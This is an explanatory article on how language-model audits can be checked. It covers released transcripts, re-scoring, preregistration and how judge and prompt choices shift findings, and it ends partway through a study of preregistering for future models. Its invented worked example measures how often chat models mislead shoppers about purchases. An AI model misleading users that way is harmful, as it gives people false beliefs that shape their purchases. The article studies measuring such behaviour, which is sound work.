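# Replicability of language-model audits: preregistration, released transcripts and one-command regeneration

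## What an audit of a language model produces, and what an outsider can check

A language model is a computer program that writes text in reply to text. An audit is a structured test of how the model behaves, and it produces a claim that others may rely on. Developers audit their own models before release, and universities, government institutes and commercial evaluators audit other developers' models. Practitioners more often call these tests "evaluations". Much of their work measures capability, such as how many graduate-level science questions a model can answer. Other audits test what a model tends to do, such as whether it refuses harmful requests or misleads its users.

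Most readers of an audit see only the claim, often a single percentage. To reach it, the auditor produced a list of prompts, hundreds or thousands of recorded conversations, a label for each conversation, a data file and analysis code. How far an outsider can check the percentage depends on which of these the auditor kept and published.

### From panel to claim

The following example is invented. Suppose an auditor wants to know how often chat models mislead people who ask for advice before buying something.

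The auditor first fixes a panel, the list of models, prompts and conditions that the audit will run. This panel has 4 models and 50 scenarios. In one scenario, a user pastes in a phone warranty that excludes water damage and asks whether the phone is safe to take to the beach. Because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time, the auditor runs each scenario 5 times on each model, which makes 4 × 50 × 5 = 1,000 conversations. The panel also covers technical settings, including the temperature (how much randomness enters the choice of each word) and the provider whose servers run the model. The provider matters because two providers can serve the same underlying model with materially different capabilities, according to *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European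 Union.

Running the panel yields 1,000 transcripts. A transcript is the full record of one run: everything the auditor sent to the model, everything the model returned, and any tool calls (requests by the model to use another program, such as a web search). Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) describe a similar real case in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, in which models attempted 40 computer-security tasks in 10 independent runs, for 400 samples in all. They removed empty and incomplete runs before analysis. This is sensible, but each removal changes the denominator of the rates the auditor later calculates. In the invented audit, all 1,000 runs finished.

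A person, a program or another language model then judges and labels each transcript. Simple programs can miss cases. Dubois and colleagues searched for refusals with keywords such as "dangerous" and "sorry", but found on reading the transcripts that models often refused in other words. The invented audit uses a language model as judge, with a written rule to label a transcript "misleading" if a reasonable user would come away with a false belief that matters to the purchase. The judge labels 130 transcripts misleading.

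The auditor stores the labels as audit rows, one line of data per transcript, and computes a statistic from them: 130 / 1,000 = 13%. The report then claims that "chat models mislead users in 13% of cases".

The claim covers more than the statistic, which is that one judge, using one rule, flagged 130 of 1,000 transcripts from four models in fifty scenarios. If the counts for the four models were 10, 20, 40 and 60 out of 250 each, their rates would be 4%, 8%, 16% and 24%, and none would match the headline figure of 13%.

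The number of scenarios also limits its precision. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* gives the example of a model that succeeds on 83 of 100 questions: the 95% confidence interval, the range to expect with other questions of a similar kind, runs from 74% to 89%. For the invented audit the usual approximation is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n),

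which with p = 0.13 and n = 1,000 gives about 11% to 15%. But this formula treats the 1,000 transcripts as independent, and five answers by one model to one scenario will tend to resemble each other. If the five always agreed, the audit would hold only 200 separate observations, and the interval would widen to about 8% to 18%.

### One audit row

Row 412 of the invented audit might look like this.

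| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Row | 412 |
| Purpose of run | final (not debugging) |
| Model version | model-B, release of 14 May 2026 |
| Provider | the developer's own servers |
| Scenario and repeat | scenario 33 (phone warranty), repeat 2 of 5 |
| Prompt file | prompts/33.txt, with its hash |
| Settings | temperature 1.0; reply limit 800 tokens; no system prompt |
| Date and time | 3 June 2026, 14:12 UTC |
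| Code version | commit 7e41c0a |
| Judge | judge model, release of 2 April 2026; rule version 3 |
| Label | misleading |
| Transcript | transcripts/0412.json, with its hash |

Most of these fields follow guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which asks evaluators to record the model version, the provider, the settings and the code commit (which identifies the exact state of the program), and to tag each run with its purpose. Without that tag, a reader could not tell the final run from a trial run. The Canadian guidance adds the version of the judge model and the prompt it received. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents that changes if the file changes, so a reader can recalculate it to confirm that the transcript on disk is the one the row refers to.

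The pointer in the last field matters most for checking, because anyone who doubts the label can follow it to the conversation and read what the model wrote about the warranty.

### Four checks

An outsider can test the 13% in four ways, each of which bears on a different link between the panel and the claim.

| Check | What the outsider does | Records needed | Link tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recomputation | Rebuilds the reported numbers from stored rows or transcripts, with no new model calls | Audit rows, analysis code | From rows to statistic |
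| Re-scoring | Labels the same transcripts again with another judge or rule | Full transcripts, the original rule and labels | From transcript to label |
| Rerun | Collects new transcripts with the same panel and settings | Exact prompts, model versions, provider, settings; access to the models | From panel to transcripts |
| Replication | Tests the same claim with newly made prompts, models or methods | A precise statement of the claim and of the behaviour it concerns | From statistic to claim |

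Recomputation takes the least work. It catches arithmetic slips, missing rows, and tables that the auditor forgot to update. *Regeneration commands*, which do all of it in one step, reduce the work further. The files can be small even when the audit was large. *Audit Without Verification* (2026) supplies analysis code and the derived data behind every reported number, with 5.6 GB of raw model responses to be archived on publication. Recomputation cannot catch a wrong label. If the judge in the invented audit had misread 40 harmless answers as misleading, the rows would still add up to 130.

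Finding that error requires re-scoring the conversations, so a checker needs the transcripts. The open release of *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (2026), a study of debates between language models, includes a matrix of 6,925 rows with labels and measures of agreement, but access to the full debate transcripts is restricted. A reader with only the open files can redo calculations on the matrix but cannot check whether a label fits the debate it describes. *ContextEcho* (2026), which measures how a model's persona drifts over long coding sessions, provides more of the underlying material. Its data package contains 116,694 response files behind 51,089 analysis cells, and the project also wrote a separate plan for a cross-judge audit.

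The labelling step can change a result substantially. *A Systematic Survey and Critical Review on Evaluating Large Language Models* (Laskar, Alqahtani and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work in which automatically extracting answers from model output produced errors of more than 10% on many tasks. If a second judge flagged 170 of the invented transcripts, the claimed rate would rise to 17%, and the two judges would disagree on at least 40 conversations, which a person could then read.

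A rerun tests whether the same panel gives similar transcripts a second time, though they will rarely be identical. Even at temperature zero, where a model should in principle always pick its most likely next word, outputs vary for reasons such as how a provider batches requests. A rerun that produced 121 misleading transcripts, or 12.1%, would therefore not be alarming.

Missing records are a surprisingly common obstacle to replication, even in careful work. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) used language models to extract claims from published sources. Its author released the output of each extraction pass, hashes of the sources and a record of how each disagreement was settled, but nobody had logged the model identifiers, prompts or settings of the extraction sessions. A reader can therefore compare the extracted claims with the sources but cannot repeat the original extraction.

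Replication needs the fewest files but the most work. Suppose another team writes 50 new shopping scenarios, runs the same four models and finds 60 misleading transcripts in 1,000. The first auditor's scenarios may have been unusually provocative, or the second team may have understood "misleading" more narrowly. Nobody can tell which from the rates of 13% and 6% alone. *Terminologies for Reproducible Research* (Barba, 2018) quotes the statistician David Donoho and his co-authors on the same difficulty in computational science, where two groups whose independently written software gives different answers can resolve the discrepancy only by comparing their code and data in detail. Good records from the original audit are therefore useful even to a team that doesn't plan to reuse them.

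### "Reproducibility" and "replicability"

The four checks have narrow names because people have used the general terms, "reproducibility" and "replicability", inconsistently. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) gives the standard definitions. Reproducibility means "obtaining consistent results using the same input data; computational steps, methods, and code", under the same conditions of analysis. Replicability means "obtaining consistent results across studies aimed at answering the same scientific question", where each study has collected its own data. The report also defines generalizability, which applies to results that hold in other contexts or populations.

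For reproducibility, the National Academies expect near bitwise agreement in many cases, so a recomputed 13% should come out as 13%. They treat replicability as a matter of degree and judge it by considering the uncertainty in both results.

By these definitions, recomputation tests reproducibility, while a rerun and a replication bear on replicability because they collect new data. Re-scoring fits neither definition well because it keeps the original transcripts but changes the method. This gap matters for audits because their results depend heavily on the judge.

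Other authors have used the words the opposite way round. Barba traces "reproducible research" to the geophysicist Jon Claerbout, who from about 1990 expected his students at Stanford to leave their work so that a colleague could rebuild the figures with a single command. Chris Drummond's 2009 machine-learning workshop paper used "replicability" for what Claerbout's followers called reproducibility, and several other fields took up the reversed usage. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) did the same when it introduced badges for published research software and data in 2016. ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) swapped the two definitions to match the rest of science. As a result, "Results Replicated" on an ACM paper from 2019 means that another team obtained the results with the original authors' materials, whereas on a paper from 2021 it means that the other team built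 its own.

Laskar and colleagues give another definition of reproducibility for language models, the ability to get the same model results again under the same conditions. This is closer to a rerun than to a recomputation. When an audit is called "reproducible", the word may therefore mean anything from a working spreadsheet to a stable model, and a reader has to look at which files the auditor released.

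### Why the checks matter for audits

All empirical work benefits from checks of this kind, but they are more pressing for audits of language models, partly because auditors often write their prompts for a single study. With a public benchmark, a standard set of test questions, an evaluator can compare a new score with the scores others have reported and investigate if it looks odd. Nobody else has run the fifty shopping scenarios, so if a prompt contains an error, the auditor's own files may be the only place to find it.

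Laskar and colleagues describe how developers also update closed models, often without disclosing what changed, and withdraw earlier versions. They cite a count from early 2024 in which only 29.3% of 212 papers stated the model version, though practice may have improved since. Even when a paper states the version, nobody can rerun the test once the developer retires that model, and the transcripts are then the only remaining evidence of what it did.

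Finally, people act on the claim, often people who could not have run the audit themselves. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 notice from the US standards institute NIST, lists business decision-makers and procurement specialists among the users of evaluation reports. It also states that consistent practices for validity, transparency and reproducibility "are only beginning to emerge".

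Auditors have good reasons to withhold some records. The Canadian guidance recommends withholding test questions about weapons, working methods for defeating a model's safeguards, and a share of any test set that developers might otherwise train on. It suggests different levels of disclosure for the public, for trusted bodies such as government institutes, and for the developer. Under this arrangement, a member of the public might recompute the 13% from the rows, but only a government institute could re-score the transcripts or rerun the panel.

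Publishing everything from an audit's final run does not show whether the auditor tried other methods first. Suppose an auditor tried three judging rules and reported only the one that gave 13%. The auditor could publish every transcript, row and line of code from that run, and an outsider could reproduce the 13% exactly. Re-scoring the transcripts under other rules might suggest that the figure depends on the rule, but it could not reveal that the auditor had already seen the alternatives. To check for that, an outsider needs a preregistration, a dated plan that the auditor fixed before collecting the data.

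## The argument for preregistering an audit, and the objections

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026), a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, makes the argument that fits audits most closely. The paper is mainly about behavioural experiments in which researchers put language models through economic games or moral dilemmas and record what they choose. An audit works in much the same way, so the reasoning carries over.

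Vaccaro borrows the idea of "researcher degrees of freedom" from psychology. These are the many choices about collecting, analysing and reporting data that an investigator can make without telling anyone. Each choice may be reasonable, but an investigator who makes them after seeing the results can find an effect where none exists, without meaning to deceive anyone. She blames this flexibility for much of psychology's replication crisis. In 2015 a large collaboration repeated a set of published psychology studies. Statistically significant results were reported in 97% of the original studies but only 36% of the repeats.

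She lists 31 such choices for experiments on language models, from picking the model to writing up the results. An experimenter can reword a prompt, switch to a newer release, allow longer replies, drop refusals or retry them, and change the rule that turns text into a label. In the invented shopping audit, 12 wordings, 4 temperatures, 3 ways of handling refusals, 3 judging rules and 3 ways of averaging over models would combine to make 1,296 specifications (complete sets of choices that each yield a result), and an auditor could defend most of them.

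In research on people, cost limits how many versions of an experiment researchers can try, because each one means recruiting and paying more participants. Standard benchmarks are cheap to run, but everyone uses the same questions and the same score, so there is little to vary. Experiments on models are as cheap as benchmarks and as flexible as experiments on people. A call to a model takes seconds and costs cents. At a cent a call, a second complete run of the shopping audit would cost $10, and applying a new rule for refusals would cost nothing because the auditor already has the transcripts.

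The published paper also doesn't show the discarded versions, so someone reading about one model cannot tell whether the researcher tested two others and dropped them, or tried dozens of prompts first. Machine-learning researchers normally guard against this kind of tuning by holding back a set of test questions until the end. Vaccaro points out that a behavioural experiment has nothing to hold back, because the experiment is itself the test.

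### How far a search can distort a result

Suppose that two models mislead shoppers equally often, and that an auditor tests for a difference at the usual 5% level. This means accepting a 5% chance of finding a difference by luck. If the auditor runs 20 independent tests, the chance that at least one of them finds a false difference is

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64,

or 64%. With 100 tests it is over 99%.

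But specifications of the same audit are rarely independent. If the auditor applies 20 slightly different judging rules to the same 1,000 transcripts, an unlucky batch of transcripts will push all 20 results in the same direction. If the 20 tests always agreed, the chance of at least one false positive would stay at 5%. If they were equivalent to five independent tests, it would be 23%. With 20 fresh runs using different prompts, it would be closer to 64%. An outsider who doesn't know how many specifications the auditor tried, or how closely they were related, can't calculate this chance.

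An auditor who prefers a clean result has an even easier search. Suppose that one model misleads more often, and that each test has an 80% chance of detecting this. The chance that at least one of 20 independent tests misses it is 1 − 0.8^20, or about 99%. A developer auditing its own product might be tempted to report only that test. Vaccaro concentrates on false positives, but a plan fixed in advance guards against both kinds of search.

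Many audits report a rate and test no hypothesis. To the objection that preregistration matters less for such work, Vaccaro replies that researchers can register the quantity they will estimate as easily as a significance test. They have good reason to, because estimates vary by chance from run to run. If 20 independent runs of the shopping audit all had a true rate of 13%, chance alone would put the highest observed rate at about 15% on average and the lowest at about 11%.

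Larger samples would narrow that gap, but they would not help where models really behave differently under different specifications. In a simulation by Vaccaro, the measured size of one bias ranged from negative to strongly positive across 2,430 specifications. A researcher could pick three models that happen to agree, and readers would take the agreement for a robustness check.

### What goes into the plan

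Vaccaro proposes a template for registering these choices. For the shopping audit, the entries might look like this.

| Field | Entry in the invented audit | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Model versions | Four dated releases, with provider and dates of access | Swapping models after seeing results |
| Prompts | Full text of all 50 scenarios; no system prompt | Rewording until the rate rises or falls |
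| Settings | Temperature 1.0; 800-token limit; 5 repeats | Giving one model more room than another |
| Retries and refusals | Retry after a server error, never after a refusal; count refusals as not misleading | Dropping or repeating inconvenient answers |
| Judge | Release of 2 April 2026; full text of rule version 3 | Changing the rule after seeing the rate |
| Pilot history | Three versions of the rule, tried on 60 practice conversations | Presenting a tuned rule as a first attempt |
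| Confirmatory analysis | Share of the 1,000 transcripts labelled misleading, with a 95% interval | Choosing another headline figure later |
| Exploratory analysis | Comparisons between types of product | Presenting a chance pattern as a prediction |
| Staged decision rule | If under 2% of practice replies mislead, use the backup scenarios | Improvising after the pilot |
| Sharing | Rows, transcripts and code, public on publication | Deciding what to release by how it looks |

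Some of these fields need more precision than papers usually provide. A researcher should write "gpt-4-0125-preview", for example, and not just "GPT-4". Access dates matter because a company may change a model without changing its name. For a downloadable model, the researcher records the exact file and any quantization, a form of compression that stores the model's numbers less precisely. Vaccaro wants prompts recorded word for word, with any worked examples, because small changes in formatting can alter behaviour. The plan should also state limits on length and time, since a model given more of either may use a different strategy.

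The rule for counting refusals can change the headline figure by itself. Suppose the models had refused to answer in 100 of the 1,000 conversations. With 130 misleading transcripts, the rate is 13% if the auditor counts refusals as harmless and 14.4% if the auditor leaves them out. Where language models do the labelling, the auditor also commits to a procedure for when judges disagree or one refuses to answer.

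In the pilot history, researchers state how many prompts they tried, on which models, and whether early results shaped their hypotheses. Vaccaro does not consider trying fifteen prompts misconduct, since writing a good prompt takes practice. But the researcher may have kept the fifteenth because it gave the expected answer, and readers should know that when they weigh the result.

A confirmatory analysis tests a hypothesis the researcher fixed in advance, so the plan names the main outcome, the statistical test and the threshold for drawing a conclusion. Exploratory analyses only need to be labelled as exploratory. Researchers who plan robustness checks list every model and prompt variant beforehand, then report the results for all of them. Results from three models that were all registered and reported are much better evidence than results from three models picked out of six after the analysis.

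Some designs have to respond to early results, and Vaccaro allows this if the researcher writes the decision rule first. In her example, the researcher adds 500 tokens of context if pilot accuracy is below 20%, and switches to harder questions from a backup set if it is above 90%. Researchers also confirm that they have not begun collecting data. They can depart from the plan later if they disclose and justify the change.

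### The earlier debate in language processing

Van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021), in *Preregistering NLP Research*, had already proposed preregistration for natural language processing. They found only four papers in the field's main archive that mentioned it. They drafted question forms for several types of study, including error analyses. For an error analysis, a researcher would state beforehand what mistakes a system is likely to make and how to sample its output.

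They also addressed the problem that researchers often work with public datasets they have already seen. They distinguished the test material from the model's outputs and from human judgements of those outputs. A researcher can still register a study after the test material exists, as long as the outputs and scores do not exist yet. This suits audits well, because an auditor may want to reuse old scenarios on new models.

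Van Miltenburg and colleagues preferred registered reports, in which a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study whatever the results. This removes the incentive to produce a positive result, and reviewers can correct a bad design before researchers run the study.

Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux (2023), in *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research*, responded with a dialogue between two invented philosophers: Zeny, who favours preregistration, and Socart, who is sceptical. They assumed that reviewers would assess each plan. Socart worries that researchers will rush to register ideas to claim them, discouraging others from pursuing the same work. He also suspects that someone who has made a public prediction will try harder to make it come true.

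The first worry is easy to address because registries let researchers keep a plan private until they finish. The second is harder to answer, though an auditor can register a question without predicting the result.

Socart also argues that negative results take more work than positive ones. A researcher can show that a technique helps by finding one setting where it does, but has to try every reasonable setting to show that it doesn't. Audits have the same asymmetry, because one transcript can prove that a model sometimes misleads shoppers, but no number of harmless transcripts can prove that it never does.

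Søgaard and colleagues proposed requiring preregistration only for confirmatory work where society can tolerate little risk of error, such as research on medical or legal systems. They argued that most mistakes in language processing do little damage and that other researchers soon correct them, while stricter checks would also make the field miss some true discoveries. The same limit seems sensible for audits. A hospital that buys a model because of its reported error rate could do real harm if the rate is wrong. A student trying out prompts to see what a model does has little reason to register anything, since no such harm could follow.

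### Objections and replies

Some researchers think that cheap, fast experiments make preregistration unnecessary. Vaccaro quotes a remark from *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (Horton, Filippas and Manning, 2023) that when an experiment costs $1 and takes 30 seconds, "it is hard to see what the benefit would be". If anyone can repeat a study with other prompts in an afternoon, a chance result should soon be exposed.

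In a 2026 revision, Horton and colleagues acknowledge that researchers can "prompt hack", trying prompts until one gives the answer they want. They recommend publishing the code and testing many variations. They tested variations of a survey question about a shop that raises the price of snow shovels after a storm, using simulated respondents with different political views. They translated the question into ten languages and had GPT-4 write ten alternative versions, plus ten designed to change the result. In the rewritten versions, respondents on the left still judged the increases less fair than those on the right did, though the pattern was less clear in the translations.

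Vaccaro replies that low cost makes registration necessary, because expense no longer stops a researcher from searching. She compares audits to meta-analyses, which combine the results of published studies and cost almost nothing to redo. Researchers still widely endorse registering meta-analyses, because the analyst has so much freedom over which studies to include.

For audits, her argument is stronger. Testing many variations exposes fragile results, but readers still have to trust that the researcher reported every variation. Horton and colleagues also use simulations mainly to find ideas that they or others would then test on people, so a false lead has a good chance of being caught. An audit often has no such second stage, and its readers act on the reported figure.

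A registration is also easy to fake when experiments take little time and money. An auditor could try 200 specifications on Monday, register the best on Tuesday and present it as a prediction. Søgaard and colleagues imagine Hippocrates examining wounded soldiers, quietly dropping the hypothesis that fails and registering the one that fits. Van Miltenburg and colleagues concede that nobody can prevent this entirely. Vaccaro relies on the pilot history and the statement that data collection has not begun. A dishonest researcher can lie in both, but would have to make a false statement rather than just stay silent, and shared raw outputs might expose the lie.

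That is only a deterrent, but a registration can be useful even after a search if the auditor then collects new transcripts. A result that was pure luck has only about a 5% chance of appearing again in them. New transcripts cannot correct for a specification that the auditor chose because it reliably favours one answer, so the pilot history matters.

Honest disclosure is feasible. In *No Detectable Change in Side-Level WER from Prompt-Level Context*, Cochran, Dodson and Nore (2026) tested whether background information helps commercial models transcribe old interview tapes. They disclosed that they had scored two cassette sides while developing their scoring program, before they froze the analysis. They also reported that the data supported none of their four registered hypotheses.

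Another objection is that any single specification is arbitrary. If an auditor could defend 1,296 versions of the shopping audit, the result of one version is weak evidence about the other 1,295, even if the plan was registered in advance. Vaccaro accepts this limitation and suggests registering a set of specifications, with a rule for combining the results. For example, the auditor might register 3 wordings, 2 judges and 2 rules for refusals, which would give 12 rates from 3,000 conversations, and promise to report the median and the highest. This works well for choices that are easy to vary, such as the judge. It does not help with choices that nobody thought to list, and somebody still has to choose the set.

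The effect on exploration is a more serious concern. Søgaard and colleagues give the example of a 2019 study of a multilingual model, which found that the model transferred knowledge best between languages with similar structures. Socart asks how the researchers could have known beforehand that structure would matter. Vaccaro replies that researchers may explore as much as they like if they label the results, and that a surprise becomes more credible when a registered follow-up confirms it. The transcription study by Cochran and colleagues supports her. It also reported, as an exploratory result, that the choice between two commercial systems changed the error rate by about 18 percentage points, far more than background information did.

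But Socart argues that if reviewers come to see registration as a badge of honour, supervisors will steer their students towards safe predictions. Vaccaro wants conferences to encourage or require preregistration and funders to consider making it a condition of grants, which would add to that pressure. This is therefore a good objection to a general mandate, but not to the practice itself. Auditors could reasonably preregister only when they want to claim how often a model does something harmful. To show that it can do so at all, they need only a transcript that others can read, however they came across it.

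The last objection is that machine-learning researchers already share their code. Anyone who doubts a result can rerun the program or change the prompt, which nobody can do with the volunteers from a past human study. Vaccaro agrees that open code gives reproducibility, meaning that others can get the same result from the same procedure. She distinguishes this from credibility, meaning that there is reason to believe the result reflects a stable behaviour and that nobody tuned the procedure to produce it. Open code cannot provide credibility, because it includes only the version the researcher kept. Reviewers could test alternatives, but they have little time, each run costs money, and they would have to guess which versions the researcher had tried.

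This distinction is sound, and it is the main reason to want a plan as well as the files. The files are still needed because an auditor who follows the plan can miscalculate or mislabel.

### Evidence from psychology

Comparisons of preregistered psychology studies with others give mixed results. Schäfer and Schwarz (2019), in *The Meaningfulness of Effect Sizes in Psychological Research*, found a median effect, expressed as a correlation, of 0.16 in preregistered studies and 0.36 in others. Scheel and colleagues found positive results in 44% of registered reports and 96% of ordinary papers, and Wiseman and Watt (2026), in *Study preregistration*, describe a similar pattern in early registered reports in parapsychology. Vaccaro cites the Schäfer and Scheel comparisons as signs that the reforms are working, along with a third by van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues (2023), *Preregistration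 in practice*, which does not support that conclusion. It matched 193 preregistered studies with 193 similar ones, leaving out registered reports. The average share of positive results was 69% in the preregistered studies and 68% in the others, and the difference in effect size was not statistically significant. The preregistered studies did have larger samples (a median of 216 against 116), and more of them calculated the sample size they needed (55% against 23%). Registered reports may account for part of the disagreement, because a journal that accepts a study before seeing the results cannot favour positive ones. None of these comparisons can show that preregistration caused the differences, since researchers choose whether to preregister and those who do may already be more careful. The comparisons are also a poor guide to how much preregistration would change in audits, because trying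 another specification in psychology often means recruiting more people.

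## Experiments on how an evaluator's choices change the finding

The case for registering an audit depends on the assumption that an evaluator's choices can change the result. Researchers can test this by running one study under many specifications when they already know the right answer. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) did this on a large scale with models that label texts for social scientists.

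### Wrong conclusions from labels made by models

A political scientist might want to know whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. She could ask a language model to label each sentence, then test whether the labels differ between the parties. Baumann and colleagues collected 37 labelling tasks of this kind from 21 datasets that already had reference labels, mostly from human annotators. They ran 18 models on these tasks, with five to seven prompts per task, and produced 13 million labels. The models ranged from ones with about a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to GPT-4o.

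They then generated 2,361 hypotheses by splitting the datasets in two, for example by the author's party, by whether a text contained a certain word, or at random. For each hypothesis, they ran the statistical test once with the reference labels and once with the labels from each specification, meaning a model paired with a prompt. When the two tests disagreed, they counted the model-based conclusion as wrong. They call such an error "LLM hacking", whether or not the researcher intended it.

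Their main measure, risk, is the chance of a wrong conclusion for a researcher who picks a reasonable specification at random. It combines three error rates:

risk = (false positives + missed differences + reversed differences) / 2

The false-positive rate covers only hypotheses for which the reference labels show no significant difference. The other two rates cover hypotheses for which the labels do show one, and dividing the sum of the three rates by two gives both groups equal weight. For GPT-4o the rates were 26.3%, 31.7% and 4.3%, so its risk was about 31%. The smallest Llama model had a risk of 50%. The often-quoted range of 31% to 50% therefore refers to balanced averages, not to the share of the 2,361 conclusions that were wrong.

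Labels assigned at random had a risk of 52.6%, hardly worse than the smallest models. But random labels gave false positives in only 8% of cases, far fewer than GPT-4o did. This is because random errors fall equally on both groups of texts and shrink any measured difference between them, while a model's errors can fall mostly on one group and create a false difference. In the shopping audit, for example, a judge that misclassified one model's cheerful tone as deception would make that model look worse than the others.

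Feasibility is the share of hypotheses for which at least one specification gives a particular wrong conclusion. Where the reference labels showed no difference, someone searching through the specifications could find a significant one for 94.4% of hypotheses. Where the labels did show a difference, the searcher could hide it for 98.1% of hypotheses and reverse it for 68.3%.

These percentages are high partly because the searcher had 90 to 126 specifications for most hypotheses, including models that few reviewers would accept. With only the seven best models, a false positive was still feasible for 69.7% of null hypotheses. This figure is a better guide to what an auditor could get past a careful reader.

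Prompt wording seems to matter very little in a regression that Baumann and colleagues ran to see what predicts a wrong conclusion. Whether the test found a significant difference accounted for 56.6% of the explained variance, the task for 20.8%, the distance from the significance threshold for 10.2%, and the model's labelling accuracy for 7.7%. Including worked examples in the prompt accounted for 0.1%, and the prompt's level of detail for 0.01%.

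This is weak evidence that wording is harmless. All the predictors together explained only 15.4% of the variance, and the regression did not include paraphrases, the kind of rewording an auditor is most likely to try. It also controlled for accuracy, which hides any benefit or harm that a prompt causes by changing accuracy. Finally, it predicted average risk, which does not measure how much a researcher can change a finding by choosing among prompts. Two prompts might each give wrong conclusions for 30% of hypotheses, and so have the same average risk, but be wrong about different hypotheses. A researcher could then pick whichever prompt gave the preferred answer.

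In one task, even a specification that scored 93% on a standard measure of accuracy led to wrong conclusions half the time. Errors were most common for results near the usual significance threshold, where the error rate approached 70%.

Human labels protected against false positives better than model labels did. A random sample of 100 human labels, with no model labels, kept the false-positive rate to around 10%. The rate was 30% to 38% when researchers used model labels or mixed them with human ones without a statistical correction. Corrections lowered these rates but increased the share of real differences that researchers missed by up to 60 percentage points.

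The experiment has some limits. Baumann and colleagues treated the reference labels as the truth and dropped texts on which the annotators disagreed. They also counted a hypothesis as null whenever the reference labels showed no significant difference, so some of the "false" positives may be real differences that the original test was too weak to detect. Their checks suggest that this changes the risk figures little, and it does not affect the finding that different specifications lead to opposite conclusions. The models are also old now, and the largest made fewer errors than the smallest, though the gains diminished as model size increased.

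### How far this applies to judges in audits

A judge in an audit does much the same job as these annotators. The experiment applies most directly to audits that compare two models, where each model's transcripts form one group of texts. Even when GPT-4o's labels led to the right conclusion, the estimated difference between the groups was off by about 40% on average.

When an audit reports a single rate, the judge's errors shift that rate. The 31% does not apply, because such an audit makes no comparison. Suppose that 130 of the 1,000 shopping transcripts are misleading and that two judges are each 96% accurate. The first misses 40 of the misleading transcripts and makes no other mistakes, so it reports 9%. The second finds all 130 but wrongly flags 40 harmless ones, so it reports 17%.

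Newer models still show this pattern. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), from the University of Stuttgart, tested ten reasoning models as judges of 600 question-and-answer pairs. Design choices rarely changed accuracy much, but detailed prompts lowered leniency by 28.9 percentage points, and switching the judge model changed it by up to 56.1 points. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that safety judges often disagreed about the same input, and that how much they disagreed depended on the criterion.

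Some of this apparent sensitivity could come from crude scoring, as when a program fails to recognise a correct label in an unusual format. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) cites earlier work that found such an effect. It therefore compares only rewordings certified as equivalent, and allows for how much a judge varies on unchanged wording. Crude scoring probably explains little of Baumann and colleagues' result, because they excluded any specification that gave unusable labels more than 1% of the time.

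Audits have the same reason to fix the judge in advance and to check it against human labels for each model separately. But a judge in an audit won't necessarily have a one-in-three chance of being wrong, because audit transcripts are often longer than tweets, the rules are different, and many real differences between models are far from the significance threshold.

### One question, 2,430 specifications

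Baumann and colleagues varied how models labelled texts that already existed. In an audit, the model under test also writes the texts, and what it writes depends on how the auditor asks. Vaccaro illustrated this with anchoring, the tendency of guesses to shift toward a number seen just beforehand. Suppose one group sees the figure 100 miles before guessing a river's length, and another sees 900 miles. If their median guesses are 300 and 700, the guesses differ by half as much as the anchors, so the anchoring index is 0.5. An index of zero means no anchoring. People typically score between 0.3 and 0.6.

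Vaccaro tested nine models from the Gemini, OpenAI and Llama families. She combined them with three system prompts (a human-like persona, an incentive, or none), three anchor distances, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions, and two rules for outliers:

9 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 5 × 2 = 2,430 specifications

The index ranged from below zero, where guesses move away from the anchor, to above 1, well beyond the human range. Depending on which defensible design they chose, a researcher could have reported human-like anchoring, no anchoring or reverse anchoring.

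This range is not an error rate, because no specification has a known right answer. Much of it may also reflect real differences in behavior, since a model could anchor on one question and not on another. An experimenter would normally average over the five questions, which would leave 486 results and probably a narrower range. Of the six choices, only the outlier rule is purely a matter of analysis. Vaccaro does not report how much each choice contributed to the range, but she published the code and outputs, so others could work it out. She also does not report how many answers each index is based on, so chance may account for some of the extremes. She describes the simulation as illustrative and takes no position on whether models anchor.

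How much an evaluator's choices threaten an audit's claim depends on which choices the claim leaves open. Differences between models don't threaten a claim about one named model. But the claim "this model misleads shoppers" doesn't specify the wording of the prompts or the format of the answers, so a reader would expect it to hold if these changed. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), a safety evaluation that registered its judge in advance and published its results across specifications, found that measured safety depended on whether models chose from a list or wrote their own answers. It concludes that evaluators have to test both formats.

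### Registering a plan for a model that does not exist yet

An auditor who registers a specification may already have tuned it on the model in question. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose a way to rule this out. It has four steps:

1. Develop the procedure on current models.
2. Register the full plan, with a rule that determines which future models are eligible.
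3. Wait until a company releases an eligible model.
4. Run the registered plan on the first one.

The method relies on the fact that nobody can tune a prompt on a model that does not exist yet. It also relies on the observation that a prompt which pushes one model towards a desired answer often fails to do so with the next.

The eligibility rule has to be precise enough for someone outside the study to apply. Thomas and colleagues suggest naming the model families and setting limits on price, benchmark scores and the share of unusable answers. The plan should also cover what happens if a company starts a new family or withdraws an old one.

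They tested the method on two tasks with no real effect. In one, models labelled 100 peer reviews from 2020 as written by a person or by AI. Since the reviews predate public chatbots, the researchers took the true share of AI reviews to be zero. They counted a "hack" whenever a model labelled at least 3% as AI. In the other task, models read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and decided on which day the person had eaten fewer calories. The later day should have been lower about half the time, so they counted a hack when a model picked it at least 53% of the time.

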